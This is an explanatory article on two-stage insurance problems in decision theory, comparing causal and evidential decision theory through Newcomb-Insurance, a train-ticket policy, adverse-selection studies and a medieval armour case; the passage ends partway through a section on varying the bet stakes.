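# Two-stage insurance problems for causal decision theory

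## Acts, states and bets: the background

A two-stage insurance problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she wants and how probable she thinks the possible outcomes are. At the first stage, the agent makes a choice that gives her evidence about a fact she cannot affect, usually a prediction someone has already made about that choice. At the second stage, she can bet on that fact or insure against it. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed (2014) presents the two standard cases, Newcomb-Insurance and Psycho-Insurance, as objections to causal decision theory (CDT), the theory that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about. He argues that an agent who follows CDT can make two choices that each look sensible but together leave her worse off than another pair of choices would have, whatever the facts turn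 out to be.

The main rival to CDT is evidential decision theory (EDT), according to which an agent should judge an act by how well she can expect things to go given that she performs it. Ahmed defends EDT, and causal theorists have answered his objection to CDT in several ways. Both the objection and the answers rely on a few ideas about bets, evidence and sequences of choices.

### Insurance as a bet

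A cyclist owns a $400 bicycle and can insure it against theft for a year at a premium of $20. If she buys the policy, she loses $20 whether or not a thief takes the bicycle. Without it, she loses $400 if a thief takes the bicycle and nothing otherwise. Buying the policy is therefore a bet on theft. Compared with going uninsured, it leaves her $380 better off if the theft happens (the payout less the premium) and $20 worse off if it does not.

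The policy is worth buying if she thinks theft more than 5% likely. At exactly 5% her expected gain from it, 0.05 × $380, equals her expected loss, 0.95 × $20; both are $19. This is the break-even probability. For any bet that wins G if an event happens and costs L if it does not, the break-even probability is L/(L + G), here 20/400. (People often pay more than this for real insurance because they dislike risk. The philosophers' cases leave that out: each dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last.)

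The same ratio is also used in decision theory to measure belief. If a person would take either side of a bet with x staked on an event and y staked against it, the probability she assigns to the event is x/(x + y), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Philosophers call this probability her credence, or degree of confidence, and it may or may not match any frequency in the world. According to the same entry, a bet on one's own future act can change how likely one is to perform it, much as a thermometer can warm the liquid whose temperature it measures. In the insurance problems the bet comes after the act, but an agent who foresees the bet may still let it influence her act.

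### Causes and evidence

The cyclist's calculation takes the probability of theft as given, but in many decisions the act bears on the probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam and notices that, pass or fail, she will have had more fun if she does not study. Suppose passing without fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5, and failing with fun −2. Not studying is then better whether she passes or fails. Yet she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not, so studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, against 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. She went wrong by treating "pass" and "fail" as though her studying had no effect on them. In these problems, a state is a fact that the agent cannot affect but on which her payoff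 depends.

An act can also be evidence about a state without affecting it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second. The result is evidence about the bias, which influences both tosses. A person's acts can likewise be evidence of facts about her that they do not affect. In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted the false idea that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. If that were true, smoking would be evidence that a person had the gene, but it would do her no harm.

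CDT and EDT disagree in cases of this second sort. They agree when an act is evidence for a state only because it helps to cause that state, as studying helps to cause passing.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box whose contents depend on a prediction that a very good predictor made beforehand. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected her to take both. She knows all this, and must now take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

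| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow defines the predictor's reliability, r, as the probability that the prediction matches the act, given the act, and assumes that r is the same for both acts. If r is 95%, the agent should be 95% confident that the million is there given that she one-boxes, and 5% confident given that she two-boxes.

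The argument for one-boxing is based on the results of the many people who faced the boxes before the agent. Nearly all who took one box got a million, and most who took both got a thousand. The agent wants only money, so on this argument she should take one box.

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted. The contents of the opaque box are fixed and the agent will get them either way, so she can only decide whether to take the $1,000 as well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* develops the argument by adding a friend who has looked inside the box and agreed to signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. Since the agent already knows what this fully informed and well-meaning friend would advise, she hardly needs to wait for the signal.

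Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer, but deny that one-boxing is what makes them richer. Business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class. They add that one-boxers took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while two-boxers took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing. Some causal theorists concede that a person who expects to meet the predictor may do well to turn herself into a one-boxer before the prediction is made, even though one-boxing itself remains a mistake. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, objects to arguing from earnings at all, because for almost any two theories someone can construct cases in which one earns more on average than the other. That seems right, but a one-boxer can still say that *this* case is the telling one. Philosophers still disagree after more than fifty years.

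### The two formulas

Both theories tell the agent to work out an average value for each act and choose the act with the highest. They differ in the weights. EDT uses

V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × v(A, K)

and CDT uses

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × v(A, K).

Here A is an act and the sum runs over the states K. The value to the agent of doing A when K holds is v(A, K). Cr(K) is her present credence in K, and Cr(K | A) is her credence in K on the supposition that she does A. EDT weights each payoff by how probable she would think the state if she learned that she had done A. CDT weights it by how probable she now thinks the state is, and uses the same weights for every act because nothing she does will affect which state holds. If an act could turn out in several ways within one state, v(A, K) is an average over those ways. This average takes account of the act's influence on its results, which is why CDT also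 recommends that the student study.

The causal formula comes from Brian Skyrms. Some other versions replace Cr(K) with a credence in the conditional "if I did A, K would hold". Others build into each state a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all these versions recommend the same act in cases like Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed sums up EDT with the slogan "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

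Apply EDT to the boxes with r = 95%:

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

One-boxing has by far the higher value. The two values are equal when the reliability r is 50.05%, so a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to favour one-boxing. Gallow illustrates this with a television game in which the sure prize is $10,000 and software predicts the contestant's choice from their social media accounts with 51% reliability. EDT still favours leaving the $10,000 behind, by 510,000 to 500,000, which Gallow considers plainly bad advice.

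For CDT, let q be the agent's credence, while she is choosing, that the predictor expected one-boxing. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever q may be.

The value of q depends on what the agent thinks she will do. If b is her credence that she will two-box, and the predictor is 95% reliable, then q = 0.95 − 0.9b. If she is sure she will one-box, q is 0.95, and she values one-boxing at 950,000 and two-boxing at 951,000. As she becomes convinced that she will two-box, these values fall to 50,000 and 51,000. EDT compares the value of one-boxing when she is sure she will one-box (950,000) with the value of two-boxing when she is sure she will two-box (51,000). CDT compares both acts at her current credence, and in Newcomb's problem two-boxing is always ahead by 1,000. In other problems, the causal ranking of the acts changes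 with q, so CDT's verdict can depend on when in her deliberation she compares them.

The causal dominance argument supports two-boxing without using probabilities. One act causally dominates another if it pays more in every state, where the states are facts that neither act affects. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whichever prediction was made, and the agent cannot now affect the prediction. The causal dominance principle rules out choosing a dominated act, so she should take both boxes. The student had no such argument, because her studying affects whether she passes. Ahmed rejects the principle in this form. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that for Ahmed dominance reasoning holds only where the states are *evidentially* independent of the acts, that is, where learning which act the agent performed would not change the probabilities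 of the states. Newcomb's problem is designed to violate this condition. Dominance therefore cannot settle the argument between the two theories, because they disagree about when it applies.

Before the agent chooses, the accuracy of the prediction is not a state in the required sense. She cannot influence the prediction itself, but whether it is right depends partly on which boxes she takes. The choice of states matters because neither option dominates in a table with the columns "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", where one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. The bet at stage 2 of an insurance problem (the "accuracy bet" for short) is on the accuracy of the prediction about stage 1, which the agent could influence at the first stage but can no longer influence once she has taken her boxes.

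### Choosing in two stages

In a two-stage problem, the agent makes one choice and later another. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* defines a plan as a specification of an act for each point at which she has to choose. The pitfalls of such problems don't depend on predictors, and an example about the weather illustrates them.

On Monday, Mira is 60% confident that Saturday will be wet. She knows that on Tuesday, without having learned anything new, she will be 60% confident that it will be dry. On Monday a bookmaker sells her, for $5.50, a ticket that pays $10 if Saturday is wet. On Tuesday he sells, for the same price, a ticket that pays $10 if Saturday is dry, but only to people who bought Monday's. Each ticket breaks even at a probability of 55%, so each looks worth buying on the day it is sold, with an expected gain of 50 cents. But only one of them can pay out, so she would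 spend $11 on the two tickets and get $10 back.

| Plan | Saturday wet | Saturday dry |
|---|---|---|
| Buy both tickets | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Buy Monday's only | +$4.50 | −$5.50 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 |

A myopic chooser decides at each stage without considering what she will choose later. If Mira is myopic, she judges Monday's ticket on its own merits and buys it, does the same on Tuesday, and has wasted a dollar before Saturday.

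A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She predicts what she will do at the last stage, then picks the best present act given that prediction. If Mira is sophisticated, she predicts on Monday that she will want the second ticket if she buys the first. Buying the first ticket would therefore lead to a loss of $1, and not buying it would lose her nothing, so she doesn't buy it. On Monday she would most like to buy only the first ticket, which would be worth 50 cents to her, but she does not expect to stop there on Tuesday. According to the essay *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, almost everyone agrees that sophisticated choice is the more reasonable of the two approaches.

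Sophistication does not always prevent a loss. It saved Mira only because declining Monday's ticket shut her out of Tuesday's offer. Suppose instead that the bookmaker sells Tuesday's ticket to anyone, whether or not they bought Monday's. Mira now foresees that she will buy Tuesday's ticket whatever she does today. If she declines Monday's ticket, she will hold only a bet on dry weather, which at Monday's credences is worth 0.4 × $4.50 − 0.6 × $5.50, or −$1.50. If she buys it, she loses $1. So she buys it and knowingly takes the same loss as her myopic twin.

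Buying both tickets has two faults that are easy to confuse. It is a dominated plan, because a single alternative, buying neither, pays more in every state. It also brings a sure loss, because Mira's net payoff is below zero in every state although a plan that loses nothing was available to her. A plan can have the first fault without the second. Suppose the bookmaker gives Mira $5 for walking into the shop. Buying both tickets now leaves her $4 up in either state, and buying neither leaves her $5 up. Buying both is still dominated, but it no longer brings a sure loss, because she makes a profit.

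A diachronic Dutch book is a series of offers that an agent accepts at different times and that together guarantee her a loss. Philosophers use such books mainly to expose a fault in the agent's attitudes. Mira's fault is that she changed her credence when her evidence had not changed.

### The source of the two cases

Ahmed's book argues against the idea that causal belief has a special role in decisions. In the preface he says that his argument consists largely of "schemes for extracting money from the people who think it does". Newcomb-Insurance appears in chapter 7, on the standard Newcomb problem. The agent chooses her boxes and must then bet for or against the accuracy of the prediction. Psycho-Insurance appears in chapter 8, in a section on dynamic inconsistency and Dutch books. The agent decides whether to press a button whose payoff depends on whether the predictor expected her to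 press it, and is then offered a bet on whether the prediction was accurate.

In Newcomb-Insurance, the objection is that a follower of CDT carries out a dominated plan, though she may well still make money. In Psycho-Insurance, the objection is that she can face a sure loss, and Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* reports that Ahmed calls the case a diachronic Dutch book against CDT. Neither objection depends on wavering like Mira's, since the agent can keep the same desires throughout and learn nothing about the prediction between the stages except what she can infer from her own choice. Both objections also turn the two-boxer's favourite argument against her. She defends taking both boxes because it leaves her better off whatever the predictor did, but Ahmed objects that her two choices together leave her worse off whatever the predictor did.

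## When buying a policy is itself evidence about the loss

In both of Ahmed's cases, the agent bets after making another choice. EDT and CDT can disagree about insurance even without that earlier choice if buying the policy is evidence about the loss.

Nadia has a $100 train ticket, which becomes worthless if she falls ill before the journey. For $40 she can buy a policy that refunds the whole fare. The policy won't make her ill or keep her well. But she knows that 70% of the people who buy it fall ill before they travel, against 20% of those who decline it, because an inherited trait makes people both keen on insurance and prone to illness. She takes the figures to apply to her, so her credence in illness is 0.7 given that she buys and 0.2 given that she declines. (Suppose for now that she knows nothing else about herself that would change these numbers.)

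| | Nadia falls ill | Nadia stays well |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the policy | −$40 | −$40 |
| Decline it | −$100 | $0 |

EDT gives

V(buy) = 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−40) = −40

V(decline) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

and recommends declining. The 0.7 makes no difference to this result, because a fully insured traveller is out $40 whether or not she falls ill. What matters for EDT is how likely illness is *given that she declines*, and it would recommend buying only if that figure were above 0.4.

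### Riskier buyers: two acts she could stand by

CDT uses Nadia's present credence in illness, c, for both acts:

U(buy) = −40

U(decline) = −100c

It therefore recommends buying whenever c is above 0.4, the policy's break-even probability. As in Newcomb's problem, c depends on what Nadia expects to do, but here neither act dominates the other, so CDT's advice can change with it. If b is her credence that she will buy, then

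c = 0.7b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.5b.

Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* defends letting the credence change in this way. An agent who can follow her own deliberation gets evidence about the state as she leans towards one act or the other, so philosophers cannot stipulate whatever credences they like for her and then apply CDT.

If Nadia becomes certain that she will buy, her credence in illness is 0.7, so going without cover is worth −70 to her and the policy, at −40, is the better option. If she becomes certain that she will decline, her credence in illness is 0.2, so going without cover is worth −20 and the policy is the worse option. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, which means that each has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is confident of performing it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the notion in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, according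 to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990).

Between the two certainties lies a tipping point. At b = 0.4 her credence in illness is also 0.4, and the acts are level at −40. If something makes her slightly more confident of buying, illness looks likelier to her and the policy more attractive, and so she grows more confident still. A slight move the other way ends with her declining. Hare and Hedden, in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, discuss theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. Nadia's decision is of the self-reinforcing sort. Two travellers with the same desires and the same medical statistics could reach opposite decisions because they began with different guesses about themselves. (Causal theorists disagree about whether either ratifiable act will do, or only the one with the better prospects, which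 here is declining.)

An evidential theorist will point out that buyers lose $40 each, while those who decline lose only $20 on average. A causal theorist can accept both figures and still defend the buyers. Seventy per cent of them fell ill, so without the policy they would have lost $70 on average, and they did well to pay $40 instead. Those who declined also chose well, since the policy would have cost them $40 and they lost only $20 on average. The dispute resembles the one about the riches of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, except that there the causal theorist thinks one of the two groups has made a mistake, whereas here she can say that both groups, on average, did what was best for them.

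### Safer buyers: no act she could stand by

The correlation can also run the other way, because cautious people may be more inclined to buy insurance and less likely to need it. For example, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) mention in *Genetic Adverse Selection* that people who dislike risk own more life insurance and are, on average, less likely to die early.

If the ticket and premium stay the same but the probabilities are swapped, Nadia's credence in illness is 0.2 given that she buys and 0.7 given that she declines. EDT now recommends buying, which has an expected value of −40, against −70 for declining. CDT's threshold is still c = 0.4, but now c = 0.7 − 0.5b, so c falls as she becomes more confident of buying.

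| Credence that she will buy (b) | Value of declining if buyers are riskier | Value of declining if buyers are safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −70 |
| 0.2 | −30 | −60 |
| 0.4 | −40 | −50 |
| 0.6 | −50 | −40 |
| 0.8 | −60 | −30 |
| 1 | −70 | −20 |

Buying is worth −40 in every row. In the right-hand column, if Nadia is certain that she will buy, she thinks she is a cautious person who will probably stay well, and she would rather save the premium. If she is certain that she will decline, she expects to fall ill and wants the policy. Neither act is therefore ratifiable. The two acts have equal value at b = 0.6, and this time any move away from that point gives her a reason to move back. On Schwarz's view, she should end up undecided.

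The reasoning the causal theorist used to defend both groups now counts against both. Buyers paid $40 to avoid an average loss of $20, and those who declined lost $70 on average when $40 would have covered them. Whichever group Nadia joins, its members would on average have done better by choosing the other act. EDT still gives a definite answer, because its calculation does not use Nadia's credence about what she will do.

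### Moral hazard and adverse selection

So far the correlation has come from an invented trait, but in real insurance markets, people who buy more cover often do make more claims. Economists distinguish two explanations. Under *moral hazard*, cover causes losses, as when an insured driver parks on a worse street or an insured worker takes longer to find a new job. Under *adverse selection*, the buyers were already riskier and bought cover for that reason. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* makes the same distinction between actions and characteristics of the buyer that the insurer cannot observe.

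EDT and CDT differ only over the part of the correlation that selection, rather than moral hazard, explains. Suppose moral hazard explains all of Nadia's original correlation, because insured travellers stop avoiding people with colds. Illness is then no longer a state in the required sense, since buying the policy helps cause it. If she declined, her chance of falling ill would be 0.2, however confident she had been of buying. CDT therefore values declining at −20 and buying at −40, as EDT does.

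Landais, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) measured that part with Swedish records in *Risk-based Selection in Unemployment Insurance*. Every worker in Sweden was entitled to basic unemployment benefit of 320 kronor a day and could pay for a better policy, which replaced 80% of earnings up to a cap. The government set the premium, and workers who feared for their jobs paid no more than those who felt secure. Workers who bought the better policy spent 135% more days unemployed in the following year than those who kept basic cover. Taken alone, that figure could be due entirely to moral hazard, since generous benefits may keep people out of work for longer.

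Landais and colleagues used a price rise to separate selection from moral hazard. After a surprise change of government, the monthly premium jumped in January 2007 from around 100 kronor to around 320, and the share of eligible workers holding the policy fell from about 86% to 78%. The researchers compared workers who dropped the policy with workers who had held it neither before nor after the rise. Both groups now had the same basic cover, so moral hazard could not explain a difference between them, yet those who had dropped the policy had a 20–40% higher risk of unemployment. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the risk predicted by facts such as a worker's employer and length of service. They attribute 25–30% of the correlation between buying the policy and unemployment to selection, and the rest to moral hazard.

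The study is good evidence that adverse selection exists, but it also gives reason not to assume that every correlation of this kind creates a Newcomb-like problem. Suppose selection explained 30% of the gap between Nadia's 0.7 and 0.2. Buyers would then have had a 35% chance of illness if they had not bought the policy. Even if Nadia were certain that she would buy, she would value declining at −35 and buying at −40, so declining would be the only ratifiable act and CDT would agree with EDT. Buying would be ratifiable only if selection explained more than 40% of the gap. More generally, the two theories can disagree about full cover only if the break-even probability falls between the agent's two conditional credences in a loss, once she has set moral hazard aside.

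### Buyers who already know their risk

Adverse selection usually happens because buyers know something the insurer doesn't. This makes it hard to use adverse selection as a real-life counterpart of Newcomb's problem, because a buyer who already knows her risk may learn nothing from her decision to buy.

Huntington disease, a degenerative brain disease, is a clear case. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and those who inherit it usually fall ill in middle age and then need years of care. Since 1993, a test has been able to tell people for certain whether they carry the mutation. Oster and colleagues studied about 1,000 people with an affected parent. Roughly 25% of them owned long-term care insurance, compared with 10% of the general population. Among those who knew from the test that they carried the mutation, close to 50% owned it,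 some 30 percentage points more than among those who knew that they did not. The tested groups were small, and the researchers had to infer the test results from later symptoms and from what people said about their own risk. But the pattern is what one would expect, because insurers' application forms did not ask about genetic risk and the researchers calculated that a carrier could expect almost $4 back for each dollar of premium.

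Suppose half the people in a tested group carry a mutation, and 50% of the carriers and 20% of the others have bought an insurance policy. A stranger who learns that a member of the group has bought one should raise her credence that he is a carrier from 50% to about 71%. If she learns that he hasn't, she should lower it to about 38%. A carrier has seen his test result, so his own credence is 100% whether he buys or not, and it would be odd for him to forgo the policy in the hope of better news.

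Philosophers call the general argument the tickle defence, after the urge or "tickle" that an agent may notice in herself before she acts. Ahmed's version assumes that the hidden cause influences the act only through the agent's current beliefs and desires, and that she knows these well enough that the act gives her no further evidence about the cause. In the smoking gene case, a woman who notices that she longs for a cigarette already has evidence that she carries the gene, and lighting one gives her no more. EDT then permits her to smoke, as CDT does. Ahmed uses the defence to argue that the two theories agree in such medical cases.

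Nadia can use it too. Suppose that the trait works by making people anxious about travel, and that anxious travellers fall ill 80% of the time and calm ones 10%, whether or not they buy the policy. If six in seven buyers and one in seven decliners are anxious, the overall rates of illness are still 70% for buyers and 20% for decliners. But Nadia now only needs to notice how she feels. If she is anxious, declining is worth −80 and both theories recommend buying the policy. If she is calm, declining is worth −10 and both recommend against buying it.

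The defence can work even if she doesn't know herself perfectly. Suppose half of all travellers buy, and before choosing she is 90% sure that she is an anxious one. Her choice would still be evidence, since buying would raise her credence in illness to about 0.79 and declining would lower it to 0.52. But both are above the break-even probability of 0.4, so EDT and CDT both recommend buying. The defence only has to narrow the gap between her conditional credences until the break-even probability no longer lies between them.

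### When the tickle defence fails

Most obviously, the defence can fail if the traveller does not know herself well enough to tell whether she is anxious, because she may then find out by watching what she does. It also fails if the trait affects how she reasons from her beliefs and desires, or how she carries out her decisions, rather than the beliefs and desires themselves. Two travellers could then feel the same about illness and money, and buying would still show which of them had the trait.

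Ellery Eells tried to extend the defence to cover more of these cases. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) explains that he assumed a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, her desires and her deliberation, and that she knows this. She can therefore also treat the course of her deliberation as evidence. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes the procedure. She calculates how desirable each act is, leans tentatively towards one, and then calculates again, taking that leaning (the "metatickle") into account. If the leaning already gives her all the evidence that the act would, EDT and CDT will agree from then on.

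Agreement of this kind does not guarantee an answer. Suppose buyers are safer and Nadia's leaning provides all the evidence about her health. When she leans towards buying, she learns that she is probably healthy and ought to save her money, but when she leans towards declining, she learns that she is probably unhealthy and ought to buy. An evidential theorist who adopts metatickles therefore faces the instability that previously troubled only the causal theorist. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies this approach to an unstable problem and finds that it gives the agent no settled answer, on a plausible reading of what the tickle is.

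A philosopher can also describe a case so as to shut the defence out. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes this one of the conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. In symbols,

Pr(C | A₁ & B) = Pr(C | A₂ & B) = R,

where C is the proposition that the prediction is correct, A₁ and A₂ are taking one box and taking both, R is the predictor's accuracy, and B is everything the agent knows that might bear on the matter. B may include private facts, such as that she hated her decision theory course or that she feels an initial inclination to take one box. None of this may change how accurate she thinks the prediction is, given her act. If it did, she might find in her own thoughts the news that the act was supposed to bring.

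The corresponding condition for Nadia is that her credences of 0.7 and 0.2 stay the same whatever she notices about herself. A trait that worked through ordinary anxiety seems unlikely to meet this condition. A predictor could meet it more easily, because his success need not depend on any feeling she could detect. Neal argues that a predictor who is only moderately accurate and relies on statistical patterns in people's choices could come close in real life.

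### Armour: protection without good news

Nadia's policy has no effect on her health, but buying it is evidence about her health. Ahmed also describes a purchase that affects the outcome but is not evidence about it. On the eve of a battle, a medieval soldier can spend what are probably his last thirty florins on a suit of armour or on getting drunk. A predictor has told him that he will be dead by the end of the next day, and such predictions are right 99% of the time, whether or not the person wears armour.

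The armour is effective at stopping blows, but the soldier's credence that he will die is 0.99 whether he conditions on buying it or on not buying it. Under EDT, buying the armour therefore gives him no better prospect of survival, and he should spend the money on drink instead.

Armour can protect people even if those who wear it die just as often as those who don't, because the predictor picks out soldiers who are going to die. If one of them wears armour, it will usually fail to save him. Armour may keep plenty of other soldiers alive, but the predictor will seldom have told them that they were doomed.

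CDT's verdict is harder to work out, because it depends on what would happen if the soldier chose differently. Assume that armour never kills anyone, and that half of the doomed soldiers who get drunk would have lived if they had worn it. A soldier who is certain that he will drink then has a credence of 0.495 that armour would save his life. If he values his life at 2,000 florins, the suit is worth 990 florins to him. But if he is certain that he will wear the armour, he is 99% confident that he will die in it, so his credence that it will save his life is at most 0.01. The suit is then worth at most 20 florins, which is less than its price. On these assumptions neither act is ratifiable, and he is in the same position as Nadia when buyers are safer.

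A causal theorist could reject the assumptions. She might hold that each act would bring about a 99% chance of death, in which case armour makes no difference and CDT, like EDT, recommends going to the tavern. She might instead hold that armour would protect him tomorrow as well as it protects anyone, whatever the predictor has told him, and advise him to buy it. Ahmed himself remarks in a footnote that CDT, at least as he formulates it, arguably gives no advice in this case. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, argues more generally that foreknowledge of the outcome creates no new problems for CDT. He thinks some of the difficulties are problems for theories of what would happen if a person acted otherwise, and the rest are old problems for CDT in a new form.

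## Newcomb-Insurance: betting on whether the predictor was right

Nadia and the soldier each had one purchase to consider, and the question was what evidence that purchase gave them about their own fate. In Newcomb-Insurance, the choice of boxes provides the evidence, and the later bet is the insurance.

### The boxes and the bet

The boxes are set up as in Newcomb's problem, but with smaller sums. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent makes her choice and then, before anyone opens the opaque box, must bet on whether the predictor got it right. If she bets "accurate", she wins $25 if the prediction was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. If she bets "inaccurate", she wins $75 if it was wrong and loses $25 if it was right. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* uses these stakes, and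 Weirich gives the same figures in his review of Ahmed's book.

With two choices of boxes and two bets, she has four possible plans.

| Plan | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

Two of these plans work like full insurance. If she takes both boxes and bets "accurate", she wins the bet exactly when the opaque box is empty, so she finishes with $25 whether the box is full or empty. If she takes one box and bets "inaccurate", the bet again makes up for an empty box, and she finishes with $75. With the other two plans, the bet adds to her risk, because she wins it when the box is full and loses it when the box is empty.

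### The bet at stage 2

By the time she bets, the agent has taken her boxes and can no longer affect whether the prediction was right. Nor does choosing a bet give her further evidence about it, as buying the policy did for Nadia. CDT and EDT therefore agree about stage 2. Both tell her to compare the two bets using her credence that the prediction was accurate, which is r whichever boxes she took:

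value of betting "accurate" = 25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75

value of betting "inaccurate" = 75(1 − r) − 25r = 75 − 100r

The two bets are opposite sides of one wager, so the expected value of one is the negative of the other's. Both expected values are zero when r is 0.75. She should bet "accurate" when r is above 0.75 and "inaccurate" when it is below. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, the expected value is $20 for betting "accurate" and -$20 for betting "inaccurate".

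### The boxes at stage 1

A myopic follower of CDT chooses her boxes without considering the bet. If q is her credence that the predictor expected one-boxing, then

U(one box) = 100q

U(both boxes) = 100q + 0

and she is indifferent. This is a peculiarity of the case, since the transparent box holds no $1,000 to tip the balance. She might take one box or both, and whichever she does, she will bet "accurate" at stage 2.

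A sophisticated follower of CDT starts from the end. She predicts that she will bet "accurate" whichever boxes she takes, so she includes the results of that bet in the value of each act:

U(one box, then "accurate") = 125q − 75(1 − q) = 200q − 75

U(both boxes, then "accurate") = 25

One-boxing comes out ahead when 200q > 100, or q > 1/2. The $100 that may be in the opaque box doesn't affect this comparison, since she thinks she gets whatever is in that box either way. She is choosing boxes only to win her bet that the predictor was right, and her best chance of winning is to make the choice she thinks the predictor probably expected.

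Her credence q in turn depends on what she expects to do. With r at 95%, an agent who is sure that she will one-box has a q of 0.95. She values one-boxing at $115 and two-boxing at $25. If she is sure that she will two-box, q is 0.05, and one-boxing is worth −$65 to her against the same $25. Like Nadia when buyers are riskier, she can stand by either act once she is confident of it. (Some causal theorists would allow her only the more lucrative of the two.)

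The myopic and the sophisticated chooser therefore have the same two possibilities: they take one box or both, and bet "accurate" either way.

### The same bet on worse terms

Each of those plans is dominated. Whichever prediction the predictor made, taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "accurate" ($175 against $125, or −$25 against −$75). Taking one box and betting "inaccurate" also pays $50 more than taking both and betting "accurate" ($75 against $25 under either prediction).

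The margin is $50 every time because a bet on the prediction's accuracy, together with a choice of boxes, amounts to a bet on what the prediction was. Someone who has taken one box and bets "accurate" is betting that the predictor expected one-boxing. Someone who has taken both boxes and bets "inaccurate" is betting on the same thing at a better price.

| Boxes taken | Bet placed | What the predictor must have expected for her to win | Win | Lose |
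|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | "Accurate" | One-boxing | $25 | $75 |
| Both | "Inaccurate" | One-boxing | $75 | $25 |
| Both | "Accurate" | Two-boxing | $25 | $75 |
| One | "Inaccurate" | Two-boxing | $75 | $25 |

An agent who wants to bet that the predictor expected one-boxing gets good terms if she takes both boxes and bad terms if she takes one. A follower of CDT always ends up with the bad terms. Once she has taken one box, she has strong evidence that the predictor expected her to, but she can bet on that only by risking $75 to win $25. At 95% confidence, the bet is still worth taking. If she had taken both boxes, she could have had better terms, but she would no longer have wanted the bet because she would have had strong evidence that the predictor expected two-boxing.

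Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces the problem to how CDT treats evidence. When an agent is deciding on an act, CDT ignores what the act indicates about things it does not cause. Once she has acted, CDT counts that same evidence in full towards her next decision. In Newcomb-Insurance, her choice of boxes changes neither the prediction nor the contents of the opaque box, but it determines which bet she will find attractive a moment later.

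CDT would not lead her to one of the better plans even if she had to settle the boxes and the bet in a single choice. It would value the four plans, in the order of the first table, at 200q − 75, 75, 25 and 200q − 25. Whatever q is, the plan with the highest value includes betting "inaccurate". Which plan that is depends on what she expects to do, and it is never the plan she expects to follow.

| Plan | Causal value if she is sure she will take one box | Causal value if she is sure she will take both |
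|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | $115 | −$65 |
| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $165 | −$15 |

If she is sure that she will take one box, the best plan is to take both and bet "inaccurate". If she is sure that she will take both, the best plan is to take one and bet "inaccurate". Schwarz points out that an agent who carried out the first plan would lose her reason for it halfway through, because after taking both boxes she could hardly still believe that the predictor expected one-boxing. At stage 2 she would then want to bet "accurate".

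### Other stakes

Two of the numbers look contrived, and a reader may suspect that the result depends on them. One is the 0.75 threshold, which different stakes can lower. With the original stakes and a predictor who is right only 70% of the time, a follower of CDT would bet "inaccurate", and neither of the plans that include that bet is dominated. Suppose instead that a winning bet on "accurate" pays a and a losing one costs b, with "inaccurate" as the other side of the same wager. The agent bets "accurate" when r is above b/(a + b), and her plan pays b − a less than another plan in every state. The bookmaker therefore needs b to be larger than a and b/(a + b) to be below r, which is possible whenever the predictor is better than chance. At 51% reliability, he could let her risk $50.50 to win $49.50. She would accept, and her plan would pay $1 less than an alternative in every state.

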